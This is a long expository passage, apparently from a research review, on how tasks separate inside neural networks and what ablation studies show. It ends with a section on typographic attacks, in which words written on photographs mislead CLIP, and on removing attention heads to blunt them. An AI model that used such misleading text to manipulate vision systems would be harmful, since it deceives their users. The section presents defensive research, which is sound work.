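Bullinaria also found that the advantage of a split network depends on how the researcher measures error during training. A hidden unit that serves both tasks receives corrections from both sets of outputs, and these can conflict. Rueckl and colleagues used squared error, which makes the resulting mistakes slow to repair. If an output unit should produce *t* but produces *o*, the correction to its incoming connections is proportional to:

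*(t − o) × o × (1 − o)*

Suppose the target is 1 and a conflict has pushed the output down to 0.01. The correction is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, even though the output is almost as wrong as it can be. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classification today, removes the factor *o × (1 − o)*, so the correction becomes 0.99, about a hundred times larger.

To find the best architecture for each error measure, Bullinaria simulated evolution. Each generation consisted of 100 networks with 32 hidden units, and the half that learned the 81 images fastest produced the next generation. The networks inherited settings that included how many hidden units connected to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both. With squared error, evolution eliminated the shared units. With cross-entropy, it produced networks in which all the hidden units were shared, and these learned faster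 than the split ones. When Bullinaria added 0.1 to *o × (1 − o)* to keep the correction from vanishing, evolution favored shared units with squared error too. The advantage of splitting seems to have come more from a weakness of the training method than from the shape and position tasks themselves.

Restricting the number of connections made separating the tasks useful again. Each task has nine outputs, so a hidden unit that serves one task needs half as many outgoing connections as a unit that serves both. If a fraction *s* of the hidden units serve both tasks, the network uses (1 + *s*)/2 of all possible connections between the hidden units and the outputs. Half of the units can therefore be shared when three quarters of the connections are available, and none can be shared when only half are. In simulations with 72 hidden units, the evolved networks roughly matched this formula, with almost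 no shared units when fewer than half of the connections were available. Bullinaria notes that real brains have far fewer than half of the possible connections.

These networks only had to learn 81 fixed images quickly. A network that must handle new photographs may benefit from a different arrangement.

### Reading a label and recognising the object behind it

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, tested whether networks share fewer units when their tasks have less in common. They trained two copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the same set of about half a million photographs. Each photograph had one of 15 three-letter labels printed over it in a random size, colour and position. The objects in the photographs belonged to 234 narrow categories, grouped into 15 broad ones.

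One network learned two related tasks, naming both the narrow and the broad category of an object (for example, "border collie" and "dog"). The other learned two largely unrelated tasks, naming the narrow category and reading a label. Both learned well. The correct narrow category was missing from the five best guesses for 14.0% of pictures in the first network and 15.2% in the second, so learning to read reduced accuracy on objects only slightly.

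Scholte and colleagues then estimated how much each unit contributed to each task by averaging out its activity and measuring the change in the network's answers. In the network with related tasks, most units in layers two to five contributed about equally to both. In the network that read labels, units contributed much less equally and sharing declined towards the later layers, though some units in every layer still contributed to both reading and object recognition. The first layer did not fit this trend and had less sharing than Scholte and colleagues had predicted, perhaps because reading mostly needs horizontal and vertical lines.

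A neuroscientist recording from the middle of this second network would find information about both tasks mixed together, but near the top would find units that mostly serve one task. Scholte and colleagues suggest that this could be why brain studies report both distributed and modular representations.

Both networks saw the same pictures, so differences in the images cannot explain the result. But the related pair of tasks is an extreme case. A network that can identify a border collie needs to learn almost nothing more to call it a dog, so sharing was nearly inevitable. Scholte and colleagues also compared only one network of each kind, and judged the sharing from coloured maps of the units. Individual units near the output contributed little to either task. Scholte and colleagues attribute this to dropout, a training method that keeps units from depending on one another, and the resulting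 redundancy may have hidden these units' role.

### Faces and objects in one network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) investigated why people have a brain region that responds specifically to faces. Their study provides the clearest example of tasks separating in a network without a built-in split. Networks trained only to recognise objects or only to recognise faces did poorly at the other task, so the two tasks seem to require different features.

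Dobs and colleagues then trained a single network on both faces and objects. According to *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022), the training set contained hundreds of thousands of images of more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object. The images were not marked as faces or objects. The network had to identify people alongside things like bicycles and pens, in what Dobs describes as "just one big task".

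To test whether the network processed faces and objects separately, Dobs and colleagues removed filters and measured how much the error rose on each task. They used these measurements to rank the filters for each task. Removing the filters that mattered most for either task mainly impaired that task. This pattern appeared in the later stages. The early layers served both tasks, as they did in the network of Scholte and colleagues.

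Ranking filters by importance can produce a mild version of this pattern by itself. Suppose a filter's importance for recognizing faces is unrelated to its importance for recognizing objects. The top face filters will then have only average importance for objects, so removing them will impair face recognition more than object recognition. For the same reason, removing the top object filters will impair object recognition more. A stricter sign of separation is that removing the top face filters impairs object recognition less than a control ablation does.

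Dobs and colleagues also found separation for other categories, but it was weaker for food and cars than for faces. Ranking would affect every category, so it cannot easily explain why the separation was stronger for faces.

The faces and the objects appeared in different pictures, which limits how far the results apply to abilities such as motion and naming. Filters that respond only to faces would be inactive on a picture of a chair, so removing them could hardly affect the answer. A model that has to name a moving object and judge its direction uses the same clip for both. Scholte and colleagues used labelled photographs, which are closer to that situation, but the separation they found was less complete.

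Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016), in *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, reached a different conclusion about faces. They modelled a study of 256 people in which face and object recognition scores were more strongly correlated among people with more experience of objects. Across six groups of increasing experience, the variance shared by the two scores rose from essentially zero to 0.59. They trained a network with one hidden layer for each person. The person's face score determined the number of hidden units, and their reported experience determined how many different examples of objects the network saw. Each network learned to tell apart ten faces, and then also ten kinds each of butterflies, cars and leaves.

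As in people, the correlation between face and object recognition in the networks grew with experience. Wang and colleagues conclude that faces and objects do not compete for hidden units, because the features that distinguish similar faces also help distinguish similar objects. The correlation did not grow with experience when the networks only had to name the broad category of the non-face objects.

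A correlation between face and object scores across networks of different sizes is weaker evidence about shared units than the ablations by Dobs and colleagues. A network with more hidden units would do better on both tasks even if half of its units were used only for faces, so the correlation doesn't show whether the tasks share one pool of units or use two separate ones.

### One prediction objective with two pathways

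The networks described so far learned from labels that a researcher had chosen. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the data instead, as when a network predicts what comes next in a video. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two parallel pathways on one such prediction objective. Although neither pathway had its own task, one came to resemble the ventral areas of the mouse's visual cortex, which support recognition, and the other the dorsal areas, which support movement. A network with only one pathway did not develop both kinds of activity. Bakhtiari and colleagues also report that the two-pathway network fitted data from mice better than other models did.

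Blake Richards, a co-author, argues in a talk with the same title as the paper that this happens because visual prediction requires two competing forms of invariance (Richards, 2022). For example, to predict the next moment of a clip of a rolling ball, it helps to recognise the ball wherever it is and to register its direction whatever the object is. Discarding position helps with recognition but removes information about movement, and two pathways can each discard different information. Supervised training did not produce the same specialisation.

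In a network with two identical pathways, either could specialise in motion. Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) controlled which one did by first training one pathway to estimate the observer's own movement, then training both together on prediction. A small initial difference between the pathways may therefore determine which one specialises in motion.

The comparison with mice measures resemblance to the brain. Deleting one pathway and then testing motion and recognition would show more directly whether the two abilities can be impaired independently.

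A network may not need separate pathways to develop specialised regions. In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues trained a self-supervised network while encouraging nearby units to respond similarly. The network predicted both the responses of the human visual cortex and their spatial division into streams. Models trained on the separate behaviours that each stream supposedly serves did poorly. This suggests that a spatial constraint on units can partly substitute for a built-in split, much as a limit on connections did in Bullinaria's simulations.

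In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that modules built into small networks specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Specialisation was more likely when resources were very limited. It also changed over time, depending on when information moved through the network and how much could pass, so a test at a single moment may misjudge how separate two modules are.

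### Which tasks help or hurt each other

If conflict between tasks causes separation, knowing which tasks conflict should be useful. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, measured this on about four million images from 3D scans of some 600 buildings. Their five main tasks were segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of thing it shows), depth, the direction each surface faces, distinctive points, and edges. They trained one network on each of the 31 possible combinations of these tasks.

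Each network that learned two tasks was compared with two networks of half the size that learned one task each, so that both arrangements used the same amount of computation. If the two-task network had divided into two unconnected halves, its scores should roughly match those of the two small networks. A large gain or loss suggests that the tasks influenced the same weights.

The table gives the results for depth with two other tasks. Positive numbers mean that learning the tasks together helped.

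| Task measured, and its partner in training | Small network, all data | Large network, all data | Large network, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, with segmentation | −5.41% | +3.00% | +1.91% |
| Segmentation, with depth | +4.17% | +1.72% | −12.63% |
| Depth, with surface direction | +2.48% | +7.12% | +15.38% |
| Surface direction, with depth | −3.55% | +1.18% | +2.95% |

Training on segmentation alongside depth made depth estimation worse in the small network but better in the large one. With little data, segmentation did much worse when trained with depth. Across all pairs of tasks, the effects in the small network had almost no correlation with those in the large one (*r* = 0.08). The degree of conflict between two visual tasks is therefore not fixed, and a researcher can't measure it in one model and apply the result to others.

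Training a network on two tasks can also improve one and worsen the other. Learning surface direction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but performance on surface direction itself tended to get worse. Standley and colleagues suggest that surface direction helps other tasks because its values are uniform across a surface and preserve the edges of objects.

Sharing a network between tasks hurts performance partly because the network lacks capacity. A small network that learned all five tasks did 19% worse on average than five networks of the same size that each learned one task. It did 0.34% better than five single-task networks that each used a fifth of its computation.

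Similar tasks did not necessarily train well together. Depth and surface direction both concern the three-dimensional layout of a scene, yet in the small network the best pair was surface direction and edges. An earlier project, *Taskonomy* (2018), had measured relatedness by how easily the solution to one task could be read from a representation trained for another. Depth and surface direction were the most closely related pair on that measure, but Standley and colleagues found no correlation between the measure and the effects of joint training in any of their settings.

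This complicates Scholte and colleagues' conclusion that related tasks share more units. Tasks can be related because they use the same information or because learning one improves the other. Motion and depth, for instance, may use much of the same information without helping each other during training. Standley and colleagues did not ablate their networks, so they did not test whether tasks that help each other end up using the same units.

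### Conflict, scarcity and training data

Conflict between tasks explains why split networks learned faster under squared error, but it does not reliably predict when separation will appear, because it changes with the error measure, network size and the amount of data. Limited resources seem to matter more consistently. Bullinaria's networks separated when connections were limited, and Béna and Goodman's modules were more likely to specialise when resources were limited. In Standley and colleagues' experiments, joint training helped much more often in the larger network.

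On this account, a large model with plenty of spare units would be under less pressure to separate its abilities. But it also has to support far more than two abilities, so its units could still be scarce relative to what it has learned. Experiments with two tasks cannot show which effect is stronger.

The network of Dobs and colleagues could also have separated faces from objects because it was trained on thousands of faces, or because faces differ from most objects in ways that any network would detect. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a version of AlexNet trained on 662,619 images in 736 categories, after the researchers had removed every image containing a face. A classifier using activity from this network's last convolutional layer identified faces among other objects with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary AlexNet. Results for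 telling individual people apart were similar.

A network can therefore learn features that distinguish faces without experience of faces. This is consistent with the finding that networks trained on objects recognise faces poorly, because performing above chance is much easier than matching a network trained on thousands of faces. The result suggests that some of the separation between faces and objects could come from the images themselves, even without a separate face task.

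### From two tasks to one general objective

In a network trained on two labelled tasks, the researcher knows which outputs serve which task and can trace every correction during training to one task. Large vision models usually learn from a single general objective instead, such as predicting hidden parts of a video or matching images to captions. A video encoder trained this way has no output for motion, so training produces no motion error that could conflict with an error in naming objects.

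Specialisation does not require separate labelled tasks, because self-supervised networks can also develop units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces or words. But we can't predict from the two-task experiments how specialised a large model will become for motion, depth or reading. Researchers have trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once, but with inputs much simpler than natural images.

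Most of these experiments also test whether the two tasks use separate units or groups of units. Bullinaria's measure, for instance, counts a hidden unit as shared if it connects to both sets of outputs. A network that used every unit for both shapes and positions would therefore count as non-modular, even if it represented the two in perpendicular subspaces.

Of these designs, the network of Bakhtiari and colleagues is most like a modern video encoder, because it learned both roles from one prediction objective. But its two pathways were built into the architecture, whereas every layer of a standard video transformer writes to the same residual stream.

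## Removing units from image classifiers

Researchers can ablate, or disable, parts of a vision model even after training, when they can no longer choose its tasks or connections. Ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged, whereas other methods make a model forget a category by retraining it. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, suit ablation because the standard tests give a separate score for each category.

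### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Some units in a classifier respond mostly to pictures of one category, and one might expect these units to matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks. The smallest recognised handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network sorted the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and a 50-layer network classified ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they calculated a class selectivity index:

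*selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)*

*a* is the unit's average response to the category that activates it most, and *b* is its average response to all other categories. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so a unit's selectivity was almost useless for predicting its importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than the rest. They warned that studying a network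 through its most selective units may be misleading.

Setting units to zero harmed these networks less than setting them to their average value. This is probably because the units output zero in place of any negative value, so later layers often received zeros during training.

Networks that had learned their task differently also differed in how much they depended on individual units. As units were removed, networks that had memorised pictures with randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five most accurate on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five least accurate.

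### Large losses in single categories

A network can lose much of its ability to recognise one category while its overall accuracy barely changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed this with several classifiers, including a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points.

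The test contains the same number of pictures for each scene category, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 per-category accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one category therefore lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for 0.10 of the 0.2 points the network lost.

The same arithmetic reconciles this result with that of Morcos and colleagues. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one category by 40 points and doesn't affect the others, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on 100 categories by 2 points each. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 0.55 points without B. B is therefore five times as important as A if importance means the loss in overall accuracy, but A is 20 times as important as B if it means the loss in the worst-hit category.

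Zhou and colleagues found that, in the scene network, removing more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-hit category more. Removing any single unit in the three convolutional layers they plotted changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point. In the last of these layers, however, removing any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

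The worst result among 365 categories will look bad partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer's activity and removed random directions instead of units. This damaged particular categories less than removing units did. Single units in these convolutional layers therefore have a special role that single numbers in a transformer's residual stream may not have.

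Removing several units lowered accuracy further. Zhou and colleagues selected units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen category. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. They seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same pictures, which would exaggerate the effect somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 40 points.

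### Redundant units

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that studies of selectivity reached conflicting results because they removed single units, which can hide the role of redundant ones. It also cites a 2018 study by Ukita, in which removing units that strongly preferred one edge orientation harmed classification more than removing units with weaker preferences. A unit's selectivity can therefore matter to the network even if the unit is not selective for a category.

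*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing some units impaired the classification of most categories, removing others impaired only certain categories, and removing others made no difference. The network also represented some features in more than one unit. Even after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers, it could recover to within 4 points of its original performance. A deficit measured straight after an ablation may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the network could regain the ability.

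Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains, removing a unit shows only how its loss affects a network that trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training. In a follow-up study, networks with less selectivity performed better on naturally corrupted images, such as those from a poor camera. A network may therefore rely on a bed unit because of how it happened to train, and another network might recognise bedrooms without one.

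### Clusters of connected units

If abilities depend on groups of units, a researcher needs a way to find the groups. Hod and colleagues grouped units into clusters and compared them with random groups of the same size in the same layer. They also tested whether removing a cluster harmed some categories more than others, using the class range, which is the largest loss of accuracy in any category minus the smallest. The class range is 28 if removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on dogs, 5 on ships and 2 on trucks, but only 1 if the losses are 12, 12 and 13.

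The clusters hardly ever had an unusually large class range. The clearest case is VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with clusters that Hod and colleagues formed from its connection strengths. They compared a cluster's effect, *x*, with the average effect of random groups, *m*, by calculating 2*x*/(*x* + *m*), which is 1 when the two are equal. This score averaged 1.205 for the loss in overall accuracy, or about one and a half times the loss for a random group. It averaged 0.790 for the class range, or about two thirds of the range for a random group, so the harm was spread more evenly across categories.

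Results varied with the network. In ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier, removing a cluster did slightly less harm on average than removing a random group, and the range across classes was also slightly smaller.

Hod and colleagues also generated images designed to excite a whole cluster at once. These images usually excited real clusters more strongly than random groups of units, so the units in a cluster seem to respond to related features. A cluster that detects a common texture, for example, could contribute to recognising hundreds of categories. Measuring damage by category would then not reveal its specialisation, just as measuring overall accuracy did not reveal that of the bed unit.

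### Masks that select individual weights

A unit may serve two tasks even when the connections into and out of it serve only one task each. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber compare such a unit to a wire that carries different signals at different times, and argue that researchers should look at individual weights instead. They froze the weights of a trained network and gave each one an initial probability of 0.9 of being kept. Then they trained these probabilities on part of the original task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The result is a mask, a list of the weights that this part of the task needs.

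Researchers looking for weights that served only one category of CIFAR-10 trained one mask on all ten categories as a control, then ten more masks, each with a different category left out of the training pictures. Every mask kept the control's final layer, so a drop in accuracy on the missing category could not be simply the result of losing its output. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing category fell by 40 to 60 points. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network that had reached 93% accuracy overall, the loss was close to 100%. Accuracy on the other categories changed little.

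Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because these also appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

The method may have enlarged these losses. When a mask is trained on pictures without airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training favours deleting any weight that leads to it. Some of the deleted weights might also have been useful, though not essential, for other categories. The masks were stable, however, as two trained separately for the same pair of categories overlapped by 93%.

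Zhou and colleagues found that dropout in the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the largest drops in category accuracy caused by removing a single unit. But Csordás and colleagues found that dropout made the drop from removing a category's own weights 30 to 40 points larger. Both results make sense if dropout encourages a network to store several copies of its information about a category. Removing one copy would then have little effect, but a mask over the weights could remove them all.

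Outside vision, the same method produced a double dissociation between two copies of one ability. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. They trained another recurrent network to either add or multiply a single pair, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The researchers then removed all the weights that a mask had marked as necessary for one task.

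| Tasks the network learned | Weights removed | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions, separate inputs and outputs | First addition's | 2% | 100% |
| Two additions, separate inputs and outputs | Second addition's | 99% | 2% |
| Addition and multiplication, shared inputs and outputs | Addition's | 2% | 6% |
| Addition and multiplication, shared inputs and outputs | Multiplication's | 1% | 2% |

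The network learned addition twice and stored the two solutions in separate weights, so either could fail without the other. But removing the weights for one of two different operations, addition and multiplication, destroyed both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on where information entered and left the network than on how similar the tasks were. The test exaggerates the overlap between addition and multiplication, because removing shared input or output weights disables both even if their weights in the hidden layers are largely separate. The two operations did share fewer weights in those layers.

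Naming an object and judging its motion start from the same pixels, and in that respect they resemble the second pair of tasks. If the same rule holds for vision models, weights that serve only one ability would be hard to find in their early layers.

### Removing one step of a visual task

Judging whether one shape touches another is closer to an ability than recognising a category is. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested such judgements in *Break It Down*, using sets of four simple pictures. In one task, three pictures showed a shape that was inside another shape and touching it, and the network had to find the fourth, which broke this rule. Other tasks combined one of these two properties with the number of shapes.

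Researchers trained ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, to pick the odd picture out of a set until it was almost always right. The task involved two properties, whether one shape was inside the other and whether the two touched. The researchers used a learned mask to find a subnetwork that could judge one property but not the other, removed it, and tested the rest of the network on sets where the odd picture differed in only one of the properties. If the two judgements used separate weights, removing the subnetwork for "inside" should harm judgements of "inside" much more than judgements of touching.

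Each of the three tasks combined two properties, which gave six subnetworks to remove. Removing them produced a statistically clear selective loss in three cases:

- In the task that combined "inside" and number, each judgement could fail while the other survived better.
- In the task that combined contact and number, removing the subnetwork for contact harmed contact more, but removing the one for number had no clear selective effect.
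- In the task that combined "inside" and contact, neither removal had a clear selective effect.

The same search, run on an untrained network as a control, also found subnetworks that could judge one property but not the other, so finding one is not evidence that training produced it. But removing such a subnetwork from a ResNet50 with random weights reduced all performance to chance. The three clear selective losses differed significantly from this pattern, and the other three results did not.

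Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network processed contact in a small, separate subnetwork and number more diffusely. But in two of the three networks they trained on that task, the subnetwork for contact had far more weights than the one for number, with about 8 million against fewer than half a million in one network. The number of weights a mask selects is evidently a poor guide to how separate a function is.

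The search also favoured separation, because Lepori and colleagues chose its settings to make the selective loss as large as possible on a different set of puzzles. Its failures to separate abilities are therefore more informative than its successes. It did not separate "inside" from contact in ResNet50, perhaps because both depend on tracing the outlines of the shapes. The experiment provides no evidence about vision transformers, since none of those they trained reached the required 90% accuracy on any task.

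### Units for faces, scenes and words without labels

Labels could produce category-specific units, because a classifier must learn every category it has to name. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) removed this possibility by using self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network typically sees two altered versions of a photograph, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one, and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other photographs.

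Training a network on one general objective produced units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing each kind of unit caused a different selective recognition deficit. The same units could also predict activity in the corresponding regions of the human visual cortex. Prince and colleagues see this as a compromise between modular and distributed accounts of the brain, since the units had distinct roles within a shared network.

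Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared such units with the brain in more detail. They used a localizer to find face and scene units in people and in self-supervised networks, then measured responses to properties such as curvature, real-world size and whether something is alive. The network units showed most of the same preferences as the brain regions. This supports the idea that general visual learning produces the specialisation.

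Of these, the word units come closest to a separate ability. But a unit that distinguishes pictures of words from other pictures does not necessarily help the network read them, and contrastive training on photographs does not reward a network for learning to read.

### Class circuits in dense and sparse vision transformers

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning, which deletes most of a trained model's weights to make it smaller, also separates its functions. Zhang used DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures with 83.7% accuracy, removed 70% or 90% of its weights, and retrained the rest to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang also retrained an unpruned control model in the same way.

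Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang's measure of modularity, which compares a network with shuffled copies of itself, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 after 70% pruning and to 1.03 after 90%. Retraining without pruning left it at 0.27.

To see whether decisions about different categories had also become more separate, Zhang extracted a class circuit for each of 100 categories. A class circuit is a set of parts that can reproduce the model's decision on whether a picture belongs to one category when every other part outputs only average values. The model has 74,160 parts, ranging from MLP units to components of attention heads. Zhang also prevented the rescaling step in each layer from amplifying the remaining signals, because this would have let a few parts compensate for the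 missing ones.

Circuits in the original model contained 15.0% of the parts on average. At most six circuits of that size could fit in the model without overlapping, so the 100 circuits must share many parts. About 2.7% of the parts belonged to at least 90 of the 100 circuits, roughly 14 times as many as would be expected for random sets of the same sizes. Circuits for related categories overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones.

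Pruning did not reduce the overlap. The circuits grew slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, and after 90% pruning the shared core made up a larger fraction of the average circuit. How a model's weights are grouped is therefore unreliable evidence about which functions can fail separately. Hod and colleagues similarly found that clusters of strongly connected units did not serve particular categories.

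Zhang then tested whether the circuits matter to their categories by deleting weights and restoring only some of them. Removing 70% of the weights without retraining cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 categories, restoring a category's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Restoring equally many weights in other categories' circuits or among random parts undid at most 42%. Restoring about as many weights from the same layers, with similar pruning scores but outside the circuit, also undid at most 42%.

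These strong controls show that a category depends on its own circuit much more than on other weights, but not that other categories could do without that circuit. Replacing a random 10% of the parts with their averages reduced the original model's accuracy by about a quarter, so deleting a circuit that contains 15% of them would probably impair recognition of many categories besides alligators.

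### Losing a category and losing an ability

A model that can no longer recognise bedrooms still recognises hundreds of other scenes, and it may still detect the walls, lamps and windows in a bedroom. It has lost much less than a model that can no longer judge depth. Ablations that impair recognition of one category mostly show that the model uses different features to recognise different categories.

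Categories are also easier to separate because each has its own pictures, as faces and objects did in the work of Dobs and colleagues. Depth, however, is present in every picture, so any units that represent it would be active on the pictures used to test naming, and removing them would disturb the signals that naming receives. Lepori and colleagues tested a case closer to this one, in which each picture had both of the properties that the network judged, and they found only partial separation.

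Damage to a category can even look like damage to an ability. NYUv2, the usual depth test for indoor scenes, contains many furnished rooms. If a model uses the familiar size of a bed to judge how far away the wall behind it is, removing bed units will raise its depth error on bedrooms. A researcher who tested only bedrooms might conclude that these units represent depth. Testing kitchens, offices and streets as well would reveal the mistake, because a general loss of depth perception should raise the error there too.

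## Removing the ability to read text from vision-language models

A photograph can contain both a written word and an object, so a researcher can remove a model's ability to read the word and test whether it still names the object. Developers also have a practical reason to remove this ability, because text in a picture can mislead a model.

Vision-language models process images and text. Some only measure how well a caption fits a picture. Others join an image encoder to a language model, here called the language decoder, which answers questions about the picture. Researchers have impaired reading in both kinds of model by switching off a small share of the model's parts.

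### How written words mislead CLIP

CLIP, a widely used model of the first kind, has one encoder for pictures and another for captions. Each encoder produces a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each category and chooses the closest. If a photograph of a cat has "Goose" written on it, CLIP will often choose the caption for a goose. Researchers call adding a word to mislead the model a typographic attack.

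In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that make the attack work. They studied five vision transformers of increasing size, named B, L, H, G and Big-G. They wrote a wrong category name on each photograph in ImageNet-100, which covers 100 categories. They then trained linear probes on the classification token, which collects information for the final answer. One probe had to identify the object and the other the written word.

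The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply, and was over 99% accurate at the last layer of every model. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP layers tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for the source of the reading ability in the attention heads.

### Scoring and selecting the heads

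To find heads that attend to text, Hufe and colleagues added words near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. They measured how each head divided the classification token's attention among the patches. For one image, the score is:

*T = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches*

The score leaves out any attention the classification token gives to itself. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the token itself, 30% to patches with text and 20% to other patches, its score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after the layers that contained these heads.

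A high score shows where a head attends but not whether the model uses what the head passes on. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score:

1. Switch off the next head and measure accuracy on photographs with misleading words and on ordinary ones.
2. If accuracy on the misleading photographs has not improved, restore the head and try the next. Stop after ten failures in a row.
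3. If accuracy on ordinary photographs is now at least 1 point below that of the undamaged model, restore the head and stop. Otherwise leave the head off and continue.

Switching off a head here means deleting what it adds to the classification token, but the head still passes information among the image patches. The loop switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with misleading words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at reading words |
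|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| Big-G | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The last column comes from a direct reading test, in which CLIP had to match a picture of a word to one of a short list of candidates. It shows that the models became worse at reading. The third column alone could not show this, because a model might ignore a written word that it can still read.

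### How selective the loss was

The small loss in ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 is weak evidence of selectivity, because the loop would have stopped before the loss reached 1 point on the training photographs. The size of the gain in accuracy on misleading photographs is stronger evidence. If the same heads had been equally important for reading and for naming objects, the loop would have reached that limit after removing very few heads, and accuracy on misleading photographs would hardly have improved.

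Better evidence comes from two datasets that the loop never used, one of food and one of aircraft. Across the five models, eight of the ten changes in accuracy were smaller than 1 point. Both exceptions were in model L, which lost 1.17 points on food and 1.74 on aircraft. Aircraft often have writing on them, so some of the loss on aircraft could be due to the model's reduced ability to read.

Accuracy also improved on pictures of real objects with handwritten notes stuck to them. On the largest of three such collections, with 1,000 pictures, it rose by 12 to 17 points. In a version of CLIP trained to recognise skin cancer, misleading labels cut accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing heads chosen for that model brought it back up to 81.4%.

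One head in the smallest model helps explain why removing the ability to read text does so little harm to object recognition. On pictures without text, the classification token mostly attended to itself through this head, so the head passed on little from the picture. On pictures with text, attention shifted to the patches. The same shift occurred on some ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright notices. A head that passes on little from ordinary pictures can't contribute much to recognising what they show. But this cannot explain the results on the misleading photographs, where the head was active and removing it improved object recognition.

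Hufe and colleagues did not report a control ablation of randomly chosen heads, so reading might have been the more fragile ability. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. They left the selected heads in place and changed how much of the classification token's attention went to the patches. Less attention to the patches weakened the attack and more attention strengthened it, whereas general damage would not make a written word more influential.

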